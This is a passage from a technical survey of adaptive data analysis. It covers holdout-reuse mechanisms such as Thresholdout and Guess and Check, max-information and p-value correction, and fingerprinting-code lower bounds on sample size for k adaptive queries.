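up to logarithmic factors. For a million queries and α = 0.01, this expression is 110,000, while √k/α² is 10 million. The proof has also passed verification in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. An earlier mechanism by Lyu, which *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) uses, could already answer about α²n² queries, but only from samples of at least about 1/α⁴ records.

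The new proof also starts from the posterior. A private transcript makes each possible record only slightly more or less likely. Giving some sampled records a little more weight and others a little less can undo the resulting bias. Gribelyuk and colleagues show that, with high probability, a single set of nearly equal weights makes the weighted sample averages accurate for all the queries in the transcript.

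The mechanism doesn't know these weights, because they depend on P, so it learns them through corrections:

1. It starts with equal weights on one block of records and predicts the answer to each query from the weighted average.
2. A second block of records, under its own privacy protection, serves to check the prediction.
3. If the prediction is too low, the mechanism gives more weight to records on which the query is large. If it is too high, the mechanism gives them less.

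Each correction reduces a measure of the distance to the good weights by at least a fixed multiple of τ², where τ is the error that triggers a correction. The measure starts at no more than ε², so there are at most on the order of ε²/τ² corrections.

A single checking block would still need about 1/α³ records to remain reliable through all the corrections, so the mechanism uses a chain of blocks whose length grows with log(1/α). Each block checks the one below it and is updated using the one above. From one level to the next, the privacy parameter halves and the permitted number of corrections falls to a quarter. The last block keeps equal weights throughout. Only the first block releases all k answers. It can do so with a nearly constant ε, so its share of the sample is √k/α instead of √k/α².

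This mechanism provides population accuracy but not, in general, post hoc generalisation with a similar α. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026) notes that Nissim and colleagues' lower bound on sample size, of order √k/α², applies to mechanisms with both properties. With a smaller sample, an analyst may find a query whose sample average q(S) is misleading, but the mechanism will still answer it correctly. This is enough for people who see only the answers. For someone who needs q(S) itself to be trustworthy, Gaussian noise already has the best possible growth rate, up to logarithmic factors.

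### Local statistical stability

In the resampling proof, the only role of privacy is to keep posterior means close to population values. Katrina Ligett and Moshe Shenfeld had already built a definition around this requirement in *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization*. Let P(x | π) be the probability that a randomly chosen record of the sample is x, given the transcript π. The stability loss of the transcript is

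ℓ(π) = the sum of P(x | π) − P(x) over all x that π has made more likely.

This loss equals the largest difference between posterior mean and population value over all queries with values in [0,1]. If a mechanism outputs one random record from a sample of 1,000, the loss is less than 0.001, because the other 999 records are as uncertain as before. If it outputs the whole sample and the records are very detailed, the loss is close to 1.

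A mechanism has local statistical stability with parameters λ and η if, for every set R of transcripts,

Pr[ π ∈ R ] · ( average loss in R − λ ) ≤ η.

A loss above 2λ therefore has probability at most η/λ. The condition allows an occasional revealing transcript and refers to a particular population, whereas differential privacy must hold for every pair of neighbouring samples, however unlikely. Differentially private mechanisms satisfy the condition when the records are independent, and so do mechanisms that output a small part of the sample. Post-processing preserves the condition, as it does differential privacy. The loss of a long transcript is at most the sum of the losses of its answers, but each answer's loss is measured relative to the posterior given the earlier answers. A mechanism that is stable only for the original population may therefore not be stable in later rounds.

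Local statistical stability is sufficient for accuracy on the population when the answers are also accurate on the sample. Suppose that queries take values in [0,1], α is at most 1/2, and a mechanism has local statistical stability over k rounds with λ = α/4 and η = α²β/1200. If its answers are within α/8 of the sample averages, except with probability αβ/300, then they are within α of the population values, except with probability β. The proof uses the monitor again.

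To see why stability is necessary, suppose the transcript often has a large loss. An analyst who knows P can identify the record types that the transcript has made more likely and submit the query that is 1 on those types and 0 on the rest. The query's posterior mean exceeds its population value by exactly ℓ(π). An answer that is reliably close to the sample average must be close to the posterior mean, so it cannot also be close to the population value. More precisely, if stability with parameters 2α and β fails over k rounds, the mechanism cannot achieve both sample accuracy and population accuracy over k + 1 rounds with tolerance α/5 and failure probability 2αβ/5.

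The two directions have different constants, and the second needs one extra query. Both assume sample accuracy, which the mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues lacks, so its answers can be accurate for the population even when the transcript shifts some posterior means by much more than α.

An exact condition does not by itself show how to build a mechanism. *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* remarked in 2022 that local statistical stability had not yet led to new algorithmic insights. Its originators had meanwhile taken the posterior view further. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021), in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, express the harm from adaptive queries as a covariance. For a query q chosen from the transcript,

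posterior mean of q − q(P) = Cov( q(x), P(x | π)/P(x) ),

with x drawn from P. A query is misleading to the extent that it takes high values on the records that the transcript has made more likely. If q hardly varies across the population, the covariance is small as well, and Shenfeld and Ligett use this to prove bounds for Laplace and Gaussian noise that scale with the variance of the queries.

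## A holdout set consulted many times

Gaussian noise degrades answers to risky and safe questions equally. A team that builds predictive models can often manage with less protection. It can search one part of its data freely and use the rest only to check whether the patterns it finds hold in the population. If most of them do, the usual reply simply confirms the pattern and reveals very little about the held-out records. In 2015, Dwork and colleagues based a mechanism called Thresholdout on this observation.

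### Thresholdout line by line

The operator splits the data at random into a training set Sₜ, which the analyst sees in full, and a holdout set Sₕ of n records, which only the mechanism can access. The operator also chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B.

1. Thresholdout adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T and keeps the result as its working threshold.
2. For each query q, it computes the difference between q(Sₜ) and q(Sₕ) and compares it with the working threshold plus fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ.
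3. If the difference is no larger than that, it returns the training average q(Sₜ).
4. If the difference is larger, it returns q(Sₕ) plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the working threshold.
5. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold T is 0.04 and a hospital's classifier errs on 12 per cent of the training records and 13 per cent of the holdout records. Thresholdout returns the training error, 12 per cent. The analyst could have computed that number alone, so they learn only that the two error rates roughly agree. If the holdout error is 21 per cent instead, Thresholdout returns 21 per cent with noise added, and the budget shrinks.

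The guarantee treats the holdout as the sample and does not cover the training set, which the analyst can overfit freely. The training average serves only as a first estimate of q(P), and the proof also works for estimates from any other source. In a one-sided variant, a query uses up budget only if its holdout average exceeds its training average by too much. This suits analysts who worry only about error rates that look too low on the training data.

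### Why agreement is cheap

Differential privacy explains why thousands of confirmations can reveal no more about the holdout set than one does. Changing one holdout record changes each difference by at most 1/n. If the working threshold were also higher by 1/n, every query that passed before would still pass. A shift of 1/n in the threshold's noise therefore compensates for the changed record in all the confirmations at once. With Laplace noise of scale 2σ, this shift changes probabilities by a factor of at most e^(1/(2σn)).

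A detected disagreement needs its own compensation. The raised threshold and the changed record can together move that comparison by 2/n, which costs another factor of e^(1/(2σn)) because the fresh noise has scale 4σ. Releasing the noisy holdout average costs a factor of e^(1/(σn)). The total is 2/(σn) per detection, so Thresholdout is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn) and δ = 0, however many queries pass. For a positive δ, the losses partly cancel and ε grows only with √B:

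ε = √( 32B · ln(2/δ) ) / (σn).

The accuracy theorem sets T = 3α/4 and σ = α/(96 · ln(4k/β)). Except with probability β, every answer is within α of q(P) for as long as fewer than B queries have had training averages more than α/2 from their population values. With the paper's constants written out, the holdout needs n to be at least the smaller of

1,536 · B · ln(4k/β) / α²  and  61,440 · ln(4k/β) · √( B · ln(16k/(αβ)) ) / α².

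The proof divides the permitted error α into three parts: 3α/4 for the threshold, α/8 for the noise in the comparison, and α/8 for the gap between q(Sₕ) and q(P), which a transfer theorem bounds. The same limits show that a query exceeds the noisy threshold, and so uses up budget, only if its training average is at least 3α/4 − α/8 − α/8 = α/2 away from q(P).

The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so it can be exponential in n. The number of detected overfits can grow roughly with n², as Dwork and colleagues point out. With α = 0.1, β = 0.05 and a budget of 1, the theorem requires 2.1 million holdout records for 10,000 queries and 2.8 million for a million queries. But each further unit of budget adds the same amount again. For a million queries, the √B bound becomes smaller than this linear one only after about 35,000 detections.

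A companion mechanism, SparseValidate, uses no noise. The analyst can submit any yes-or-no check of the whole holdout, such as whether a model refitted there selects different variables, and the mechanism stops after B checks have failed. Suppose every check fixed in advance would fail by chance with probability at most p. With B = 3, the probability that the 1,000th adaptive check fails by chance is at most about 170 million times p, because there are about that many patterns of results with at most three failures. If p is 10⁻¹², a false alarm is still very unlikely. Without a limit on failures, the factor would be on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

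### An experiment with 10,000 attributes

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes. In the first experiment, they drew each attribute independently from a standard normal distribution and picked each label's sign at random, so no classifier could be right more than half the time.

The analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label (the average of their product) on both the training set and the holdout. An attribute qualified if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least 0.01 in absolute value, which is one standard deviation of a correlation arising by chance. The analyst then built a classifier that took a vote of the qualifying attributes with the largest training correlations, weighting each by the sign of its correlation. The analyst measured the classifier's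 accuracy on the same holdout used to select its attributes.

With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63 per cent on both the training set and the ordinary holdout, averaged over 100 runs, but only 50 per cent on fresh data. The size of the error follows from the selection rule. About 5 per cent of the useless attributes, or 500, qualify by chance, and their holdout correlations average 0.015 in the chosen direction. Summed over 500 attributes, this gives a mean of 7.6, with a standard deviation of 22.4. A normal variable with that mean and standard deviation is positive 63 per cent of the time.

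When the analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout with T = 0.04, this error disappeared. A chance correlation typically differs by only 0.014 between the two sets, so the analyst usually got the training value back and learned almost nothing about the holdout. The finished classifier did much better on the training set than on the holdout, so Thresholdout detected the difference and reported an accuracy near 50 per cent. When the two accuracies were within 0.04, its report could be off by up to 0.04.

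In the second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a mean of 0.06 in the direction of the label. A vote of those 20 alone is right 61 per cent of the time. When they vote with hundreds of useless attributes, 500 in all, the true accuracy is only about 52 per cent, while the accuracy measured on the ordinary holdout would be about 65. Dwork and colleagues report that the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, without overfitting to the holdout. They add that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap would have helped, since both would use the same records to select the attributes and judge the result.

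### Disputes about the constants

These experiments do not test the theorem. A threshold of 0.04 corresponds to α = 0.053, for which the theorem requires about 7.3 million holdout records for 10,000 queries, even with a budget of 1. The experiments had 10,000 holdout records and used Gaussian noise instead of Laplace noise. Dwork and colleagues say that their settings are below what the proof needs, and that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

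With those values, Thresholdout often performs worse than simpler methods. For 10,000 queries with α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, plain Gaussian noise requires fewer than half as many records as Thresholdout requires to detect a single overfit.

In *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, De Stefani and Upfal (2019) calculate that, for ten queries, a budget of 1 and an error of 0.5, Thresholdout needs almost 1,000 times as many records as their own procedure, RadaBound, which needs 4,000. This factor matches the larger of the theorem's two bounds, which is about 4.2 million for β = 0.1, but the smaller bound, about 37,000, is sufficient. An error of 0.5 is also a poor test, because a mechanism that always answers 1/2 achieves it with no data.

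RadaBound is not a safe replacement either. It returns exact holdout averages and stops when the Rademacher complexity of the queries asked so far is too large. This complexity measures how well the best of those queries can match random signs attached to the records. De Stefani and Upfal's proof conditions only on the event that earlier answers were within the tolerance, but the analyst sees the exact averages, which reveal much more. In the majority-vote attack with 100,000 records and 100,000 features, the complexity of all the queries together is at most 0.016. RadaBound would therefore certify an error of about 0.04 for the final query, whose real gap is 0.29.

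*The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) improved the analysis of Thresholdout, reducing the growth of the √B bound from (ln k)^1.5 to ln k. It also proposed a related mechanism that charges for its answers so that it can buy fresh records instead of shutting down permanently. The mechanism hides two datasets from the analyst and returns a noisy average from one of them as long as the two roughly agree. When they disagree, it retires both, which can then serve as public training data, and buys two new ones three times as large.

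The analyst whose query caused the disagreement pays any part of the cost of the new data that the money already collected does not cover. Every other query costs a small fee, which falls as the total number of queries rises. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, an analyst who asks 1,000 queries fixed in advance pays at most the price of about 76,000 records, with probability at least 0.95. This bill grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, but for adaptive queries it can grow with the square root. Adaptive analysts therefore pay to replace the data they use up, without anyone having to identify them as adaptive.

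### Max-information

Thresholdout relies on privacy and SparseValidate on short outputs. To cover both kinds of argument, and analyses that mix them, Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information. Let W be the output of a mechanism on the sample S, and let S′ be another sample from the same population, drawn independently of W. The mechanism has β-approximate max-information of at most b bits if, for every event O that involves a sample and an output,

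Pr[ (S, W) ∈ O ] ≤ 2^b · Pr[ (S′, W) ∈ O ] + β.

The event can be any failure that might occur after the analyst has seen W, such as choosing a query with a large gap. On the right-hand side, the sample is independent of the choice, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. For a gap above α, the total failure probability is therefore at most 2^b · 2exp(−2α²n) + β, which is a post hoc generalisation guarantee.

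Unlike mutual information, max-information also controls rare failures. With β = 0, ten bits of max-information can raise a failure probability of one in a million to at most about one in a thousand, whereas ten bits of mutual information could raise it to about 25 per cent.

A mechanism with R possible outputs has β-approximate max-information of at most log₂(R/β) bits. For a differentially private mechanism with δ = 0 and a sample of independent records, the bound is

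b = log₂(e) · ( ε²n/2 + ε · √( n · ln(2/β) / 2 ) ).

The proof fixes an output and treats the logarithm of its probability as a function of the sample. Changing one record changes this logarithm by at most ε, so on most samples the logarithm is not far above its average.

Post-processing does not increase max-information. If the bounds on successive steps hold for every distribution of samples, their bits and their allowances β add up. Private steps and steps with short outputs can therefore be combined in any order, but the bound for private steps is much larger, log₂(e) · εn, when the records are not assumed to be independent.

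### Correcting p-values after selection

Hypothesis tests need this more general argument because a single record can change a p-value substantially, so transfer theorems for averages do not cover them. Suppose an analyst explores a sample with a mechanism of known max-information, chooses a hypothesis and tests it on the same sample. To keep the probability of a false discovery at or below a significance level s, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis only if the p-value is at most

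(s − β) / 2^b.

Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) prove this in a few lines in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*. Let t be the corrected threshold. The bad event is that the selected null hypothesis is true but its p-value is at most t. On an independent sample, this event has probability at most t, by the definition of a p-value. On the real sample, it therefore has probability at most 2^b · t + β, which equals s.

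The table shows the correction for 100,000 records, s = 0.05 and β = 0.002, when the exploration is private with δ = 0. The second column gives the Laplace noise if the analyst uses the whole ε for one published share.

| ε of the exploration | Noise scale, in percentage points | Max-information, in bits | Corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| 0.003 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 0.0053 |
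| 0.01 | 0.1 | 15.7 | 0.0000009 |

An analyst who has seen one proportion with a noise scale of one percentage point only has to halve the usual significance threshold. If the noise scale is ten times smaller, almost no result counts as significant unless it is overwhelming. The max-information correction can also be stricter than necessary when a direct argument exists. If the exploration has 20 possible outcomes, the union bound gives a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025, but the max-information correction gives at most 0.00003.

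With a positive δ, an analyst could take many more steps of exploration for the same correction. Rogers and colleagues proved that mechanisms of this kind also have bounded max-information when the records are independent. For ε up to 1/2 and δ below ε, the bound is

b of order ε²n + n√(δ/ε), with β = e^(−ε²n) plus a term of order n√(δ/ε).

The proof reveals the sample one record at a time and measures how much the output changes the probability of each record. With positive δ, a few of these changes can be very large. The proof sets them aside, adds their small total probability to β, and shows that the remaining changes rarely have a large sum. δ has to be far below ε/n² for the set-aside part to be negligible. The constants are also large. The leading term in the proof is 72ε²n bits, or 7.2 bits in the first row of the table, where the bound for δ = 0 is 0.92 bits in total. The requirement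 of independent records also limits how such steps combine, because an earlier output can make the records dependent.

### Guessed intervals, checked on held-out data

A mechanism's actual errors are often much smaller than its proven bounds. In tests with 5,000 records, *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* found a wide gap between the best provable error bound for Thresholdout and the largest error that any attack achieved, and the gap grew with the number of queries. The paper proposes Guess and Check, which lets the operator claim a narrow error margin without proof and tests the claim on held-out records.

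The operator sets aside n_h records as a holdout and gives the rest to any mechanism, which guesses an answer a and a margin w for each query. For the i-th query, after f failed checks, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the query's exact average on the holdout and a tolerance τ = √( ln(2/βᵢ) / 2n_h ), which is Hoeffding's margin for a failure probability βᵢ.
2. If the guess a lies within w − τ of the holdout average, release a and w unchanged.
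3. Otherwise, count a failure and release the holdout average, rounded to a multiple of γ, with the margin w. The rounding is as coarse as it can be while the margin remains valid.
4. If no rounding is coarse enough to be possible and fine enough to be valid, stop.

A passed check is valid because the holdout average is within τ of q(P) and the guess is within w − τ of the holdout average. To allow for adaptive queries, the procedure counts everything the analyst could have learned from the holdout. A passed check has one possible reply and a failed check has about 1/γ, so the number of histories with f failures before query i is at most

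ν = (number of ways to place f failures among i − 1 queries) · (1/γ₁) · … · (1/γ_f).

The procedure sets βᵢ = β · c_{i−1} · c_f / ν, where c_j = 6/(π²(j + 1)²). The weights c_j sum to 1 over all j, so a union bound covers every history, and with probability at least 1 − β all the intervals contain their population values. The operator does not have to limit the number of queries in advance.

With 10,000 holdout records, β = 0.05 and no failures so far, the tolerance at the 10,000th query is 0.034. A guess with a margin of 0.1 passes if it is within 0.066 of the holdout average. After four failures the tolerance is about 0.060, and the guess has to be within 0.040. Each failure raises the tolerance because it adds both its position and its rounded answer to the count. Thresholdout uses noise to reduce the effect of each failure, but its theorem has far larger constants.

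In the paper's experiments, an artificial analyst asked up to 40,000 queries with a target margin of 0.1 and β = 0.05. With guesses from a Gaussian mechanism, Guess and Check answered about 100 times as many queries as the best proven bound for that mechanism allowed. It outperformed both sample splitting and rounded averages with at least 2,000 records. With guesses from Thresholdout and at least 8,000 records, it answered almost 100 times as many again.

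In another run with 30,000 records, the operator started with a margin of 0.06 and widened it by 40 per cent after each failed check, up to a maximum of 0.17. Only four checks failed in 40,000 queries, and the margin was almost always less than twice the actual error. The paper also describes a sharper tolerance for queries with population values near 0 or 1. For queries with a true value of 0.9 and a margin of 0.05, this tolerance allowed almost a hundred times as many answers.

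The size of these gains depends on the analyst. In the experiments, only 199 of the 40,000 queries used earlier answers. These were at square-numbered positions (the 4th, 9th, 16th and so on), and the operator tuned each mechanism to this pattern. An analyst who attacked at every step would cause more failures, and the procedure would have to widen its margins or stop much earlier. The intervals it had already released would still be valid with the stated probability.

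## An analyst who traces the sample: the limit on the number of queries

Both Gaussian noise and votes from random records can answer about n² adaptive queries. No mechanism can do much better if the records have enough attributes, because an analyst who knows only n, k and α can use a single strategy to defeat every mechanism after about n² queries. The attack on deterministic mechanisms needs only about n log n queries, but the analyst must know the mechanism's program.

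### Fingerprinting codes

The strategy comes from work on digital piracy. Suppose a company sells a film to N users and hides a different pattern of marks in each copy. Up to n of them may combine their copies into a pirated one. Wherever all their copies have the same mark, the pirated copy has it too. Dan Boneh and James Shaw introduced fingerprinting codes, which choose the marks so that the company can trace the pirated copy to at least one of the pirates. Gábor Tardos later found codes that need only n² marks, up to a logarithmic factor.

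Hardt and Ullman used these codes against mechanisms. The possible records correspond to the users, and the n records in the sample to the pirates. Each query gives every possible record a mark of 0 or 1, and the mechanism's answer, rounded to 0 or 1, is the mark in the pirated copy. If all sampled records have the value 1, an accurate answer rounds to 1. After about n² queries, the analyst can therefore identify one record in the sample. The analyst excludes this record from all later queries, so the mechanism can no longer use it, and starts again with a new code. After almost n stages, the mechanism has too few useful records left to answer accurately. The attack takes about n³ queries, so answering k queries accurately requires at least on the order of k^(1/3) records.

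The repetition is necessary because an ordinary code may expose only one pirate, for example if the group releases one member's copy unchanged. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) avoids this repetition with codes designed for a television series. The company watches the pirated episodes as they appear and cancels the subscription of each user it identifies. The remaining pirates must then rely on their own copies, which exposes them in turn. About n² episodes are enough to catch the whole group.

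The code may wrongly accuse up to one user in 1,000. In data analysis, these false accusations change a query's population value by at most 0.001, and tolerating them saves a logarithmic factor. Answering k adaptive queries therefore requires a sample of at least order √k, even if the permitted error is a constant. The attack succeeds even against a mechanism that answers only slightly more than half of the queries accurately. Private mechanisms already reach this limit, so Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient mechanism for arbitrary adaptive queries "may as well be differentially private".

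A dilution argument, which *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* uses for quantum measurements, extends the bound to smaller errors. Suppose a hard population defeats every mechanism with a permitted error of 1/4. For a smaller α, let each record come from this population with probability 4α and otherwise be a blank, on which every query is 0. This multiplies every population value by 4α, so the analyst can divide each answer by 4α to recover an answer to the original query, which turns an error of α into an error of 1/4. Only about 4αn of the n records are useful to the mechanism. This number must be at least of order √k, so n must be at least of order √k/α.

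Gaussian noise needs about √k/α² records, which for α = 0.01 is 100 times as many.

### Scores as weak evidence

Nissim and colleagues closed this gap for mechanisms that have post hoc generalisation as well as population accuracy. Their analyst can't identify the sampled records one by one, because for small α a differentially private mechanism can answer all the queries without letting anyone tell with confidence whether a given record is in the sample. Nissim and colleagues estimate that their attack identifies records better than guessing by only an amount of order α. The analyst therefore keeps a score for every possible record and combines all the scores in one final query.

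The attack is easiest to follow for a natural mechanism, which receives only the query's values on its own sample.

1. The population is uniform over N = 8n/α types of record. Each type starts with a score of 0.
2. In each of k rounds, the analyst draws a number p uniformly between 0 and 1. Each type independently gets the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, except that types the analyst has already accused always get 0.
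3. The mechanism returns an answer a. The analyst adds (a − p) · (q(i) − p) to the score of each type i that is not yet accused, after limiting a − p to the range from −10α to 10α.
4. The analyst accuses every type whose score, positive or negative, has exceeded τ − 10α in size, where τ = 30α · √(2k · ln(96/α)) + 10α. An accused type's score no longer changes, so no score ever exceeds τ.
5. After k rounds, the analyst asks a last query, which gives each type its score divided by τ.

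The last query takes values between −1 and 1, which affects only the constants.

Suppose p is 0.6 and the mechanism answers 0.61. A type with the value 1 gains 0.01 · 0.4 = 0.004, and a type with the value 0 loses 0.01 · 0.6 = 0.006. For a type outside the sample, the gain has probability 0.6 and the loss 0.4, so the expected change is zero. This holds for any answer, because a natural mechanism never receives the values outside its sample, so they might as well be drawn after the interaction is over. The scores of these types are therefore random walks around zero and are typically of order α√k in size.

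The types in the sample differ because their values influenced the answer. If slightly more of them than expected have the value 1, the answer tends to lie above p, and the types with that value gain.

### The fingerprinting lemma

A mechanism might try to answer without letting the sample influence it in this way. The fingerprinting lemma shows that it would then have to be inaccurate. Let p be uniform between 0 and 1, let x₁, …, x_m be independent and equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, and let x̄ be their average. For every function f with values between 0 and 1,

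E[ (f(x) − p) · Σ(xᵢ − p) ] + E| f(x) − x̄ | ≥ 1/12.

If x contains the query's values on the sample and f(x) is the answer, the first term is the expected increase in the sample's total score, and the second is the answer's expected distance from the sample average. At least one of them must be sizeable.

For a mechanism that answers with the exact average, the first term is 1/6 and the second is 0. For a mechanism that always answers 1/2, the first term is 0 but the second is at least 1/4. Adding independent noise to the average makes the individual scores more variable but leaves the first term at 1/6.

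To prove the lemma, let g(p) be the expected answer for a given p. The expected value of f(x) · Σ(xᵢ − p) is p(1 − p) · g′(p), so the answer is more correlated with the data when it responds more strongly to p. Integrating by parts over p turns this into the integral of (2p − 1) · g(p). This integral is 1/6 if g(p) = p, and otherwise falls below 1/6 by at most the expected distance between the answer and x̄. The sum in the lemma is therefore at least 1/6, which is a stronger bound than the stated 1/12.

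Drawing p at random is essential because it forces the mechanism to use its sample to answer accurately. In the majority-vote attack, every first-stage query has a population value of 1/2, so a mechanism that answers 1/2 is accurate and reveals nothing about its sample. Rounding the answers does not stop them from depending on the sample when p is random, because p sometimes falls close to the boundary between two rounded answers, and the sample then determines which one the mechanism gives.

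Suppose a mechanism holds 100,000 records and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If we ignore the limits and accusations, the types in the sample have an average score of 0.17 after 100,000 rounds, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.3. About 55 per cent of the sampled types have a positive score, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The query "is this type's score positive?" therefore has a gap of 0.05, even though a type's score is almost no evidence of whether that type is in the sample. A majority vote over 100,000 features produces the same gap against this mechanism.

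### From scores to a number of queries

If the mechanism's answers and the sample averages stay within α of the population values, the total score of the sample reaches at least k/18 with high probability. The average score of a sampled type is then at least k/(18n). For large k, τ is about 42α · √(k · ln(96/α)), so the last query has a sample average of at least about

√k / ( 764 · nα · √ln(96/α) ).

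Its population value is close to zero. The types outside the sample have scores that nearly cancel, and the sampled types make up only α/8 of the population. The gap therefore exceeds α once k is of order

α⁴ · n² · log(1/α).

Solving for n shows that a mechanism with both properties needs a sample of order at least

√k / ( α² · √log(1/α) ).

This matches the upper bound for Gaussian noise up to logarithmic factors. Yu-Xiang Wang independently proved a similar bound for mechanisms that receive only the sample average of each query, a restriction that excludes sample splitting.

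The theorem describes growth rates but gives no useful figures for a particular sample. The constant in front of α⁴n² · ln(96/α) is more than half a million, and the proof as written needs α to be below about 0.0006 and at least of order √(log n / n). The attack needs far fewer queries than these constants suggest. In the example with Gaussian noise, it reaches a gap of 0.05 when k is only 1.6 times α⁴n².

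### Accusing the types with high scores

Without accusations, a mechanism could concentrate nearly all of the evidence in a few records. If it answered every query from the first 1 per cent of its sample, those records would get very high scores and the others would stay near zero. The last query's values can't exceed 1, so the exposed records could raise its sample average by only 0.01. Lyu and Talwar (2024), in *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry*, also note that an analyst can't use a tiny exposed part of the data to create a large gap on the whole sample.

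Once a type is accused, every later query gives it the value 0. A mechanism that kept relying on accused records would answer close to 0 and soon be wrong, so it has to use the records that have not been accused.

The mechanism can respond by using fresh records each time, but the accused types then make up a growing share of the sample. Suppose this share reaches 6α. Accused types make up at most α/4 of the population, so setting them to 0 lowers the sample average much more than the population value. In a round with p of at least 3/4, the difference is at least 4.5α, and other deviations reduce it by at most 1.5α. The remaining gap is at least 3α, so the analyst has found a misleading query before reaching the last one. A quarter of all rounds have such a p, so twenty further rounds are almost certain to include one.

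### The revised proof

The original conference paper and the current version use the same attack but differ at an important step. In the conference paper, Nissim and colleagues showed that the total score has a large expected value and concluded directly that the total is large with high probability. This does not follow in general. For example, a quantity that equals 100 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise 0 has an expected value of 1 but is nearly always 0.

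The current version proves the step in full. Nissim and colleagues replace the mechanism with a patched one, which returns the exact sample average whenever the original answer would be more than 3α from it. The two mechanisms behave identically until the patch is first needed. At that point the original has already failed, because either its answer or the sample average must be more than α from the population value.

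For the patched mechanism, every round raises the expected total score by at least 1/13, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Counting stops if too many types have been accused. Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to sums whose terms may depend on earlier ones, then shows that the total is unlikely to fall more than k/48 below its expected growth. If counting does not stop early, the total is therefore likely to be at least k/18.

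The repair slightly weakens the bound, which was of order √k/α² in the conference paper and now has an extra factor of √log(1/α) in the denominator. The revised theorem also specifies which values of α it covers.

### Masks that hide the query

A mechanism that is not natural receives the whole query, so it could estimate p from the values on all N types and answer with p itself. The scores in the sample would then no longer rise. To prevent this, the analyst has to hide the query's values on all types outside the sample.

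Nissim and colleagues do this with a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each bit of a random key only once. Each type i has its own key of k random bits, and a record consists of the type's number and its key. In round j, the analyst masks the intended value for type i with the j-th bit of that type's key, flipping the value if the bit is 1 and leaving it unchanged if the bit is 0. The query contains the masked values and an instruction to unmask the value for a record's type with the j-th bit of the key in that record.

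Suppose type 7 has key bit 1 and intended value 0, so the masked value is 1. A mechanism with a record of type 7 uses the key bit in that record to recover the 0. Without such a record, it has only the masked value, which could equally be a 0 masked with key bit 1 or a 1 masked with key bit 0.

To prove that this is enough, Nissim and colleagues turn an arbitrary mechanism into a natural one. The natural mechanism draws random keys for all types, attaches them to its records and runs the arbitrary mechanism on the result. Where it lacks a query's value, it substitutes 0 before applying the mask. This doesn't change the distribution of the arbitrary mechanism's input, since masked values with unknown keys are fair coin flips in either case. The two mechanisms therefore fail with the same probability, so the lower bound for natural mechanisms also holds for arbitrary ones. The last query needs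 no mask, because the gap between its sample average and its population value does not depend on the mechanism's answer.

This construction needs high-dimensional data, because each record must contain one key bit for every query. With 10,000 queries, a record has more than 10,000 yes-or-no attributes. Some requirement of this kind is unavoidable, because private multiplicative weights works with a smaller sample when there are far fewer attributes than queries.

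Much shorter records are enough when the mechanism has realistic computing power. The analyst gives each type a short random seed and uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch it into k key bits, which an efficient mechanism can't distinguish from random ones. The length of a record can then be (n + k)^c for any constant c > 0, plus a logarithmic term. The only reason this version of the theorem doesn't apply to private multiplicative weights is that the mechanism is too slow.

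Hardt and Ullman point out that under a stronger but standard cryptographic assumption, the number of attributes only has to grow somewhat faster than log n for the limit to hold. This is close to the smallest number possible, because uniform convergence already prevents overfitting on data with noticeably fewer attributes. For efficient mechanisms, the limit therefore applies to nearly all data for which overfitting is a problem.

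### Accuracy without post hoc generalisation

The theorem of Nissim and colleagues assumes that, with probability at least 0.99, every answer and every sample average lies within α of the population value. If the sample is too small for this, the analyst finds a query for which either the mechanism's answer or the sample average is off by more than α, but the theorem does not establish which.

The scores show why accuracy alone is easier to achieve. While the answers remain accurate, the sample's total score grows by at least a constant amount per round, but it can't exceed nτ because no score is larger than τ. A mechanism must therefore become inaccurate by the time k is of order nτ. Since τ is of order α√k, up to a logarithmic factor, this gives a sample size of √k/α. Post hoc generalisation fails much sooner, when the total reaches only αnτ and the last query has a gap of α, which adds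 a second factor of 1/α to the sample size.

For several years it was unclear whether a better attack could obtain the bound √k/α² from accuracy alone. Lyu and Talwar called this an important open question and made progress on the number of rounds instead. Their analyst sends about 1/α² queries at once and looks at the answers only between batches. For a million queries and α = 0.01, this means about 100 rounds of 10,000 queries each. They summarise the result as a sample size of √k/α², but their k is the number of rounds, and the analyst asks k/α² queries. If k is instead the number of queries, the bound is still of order √k/α, up to a logarithmic factor.

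*Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* still listed the question as open in October 2026. The following month, Gribelyuk and colleagues settled it by publishing a mechanism that answers k queries accurately from about √k/α + 1/α² records. No attack can therefore prove the larger bound from accuracy alone. The number of records their mechanism needs matches the known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, since even a single query requires on the order of 1/α² records.

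The table lists the lower bounds on the sample size for k adaptive queries, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source | Required of the mechanism | Sample size at least |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and Ullman | Population accuracy, constant error | k^(1/3) |
| Steinke and Ullman | Population accuracy, constant error | √k |
| The same attack on a diluted population | Population accuracy within α | √k/α |
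| Nissim and colleagues | Population accuracy and post hoc generalisation within α | √k/α² |
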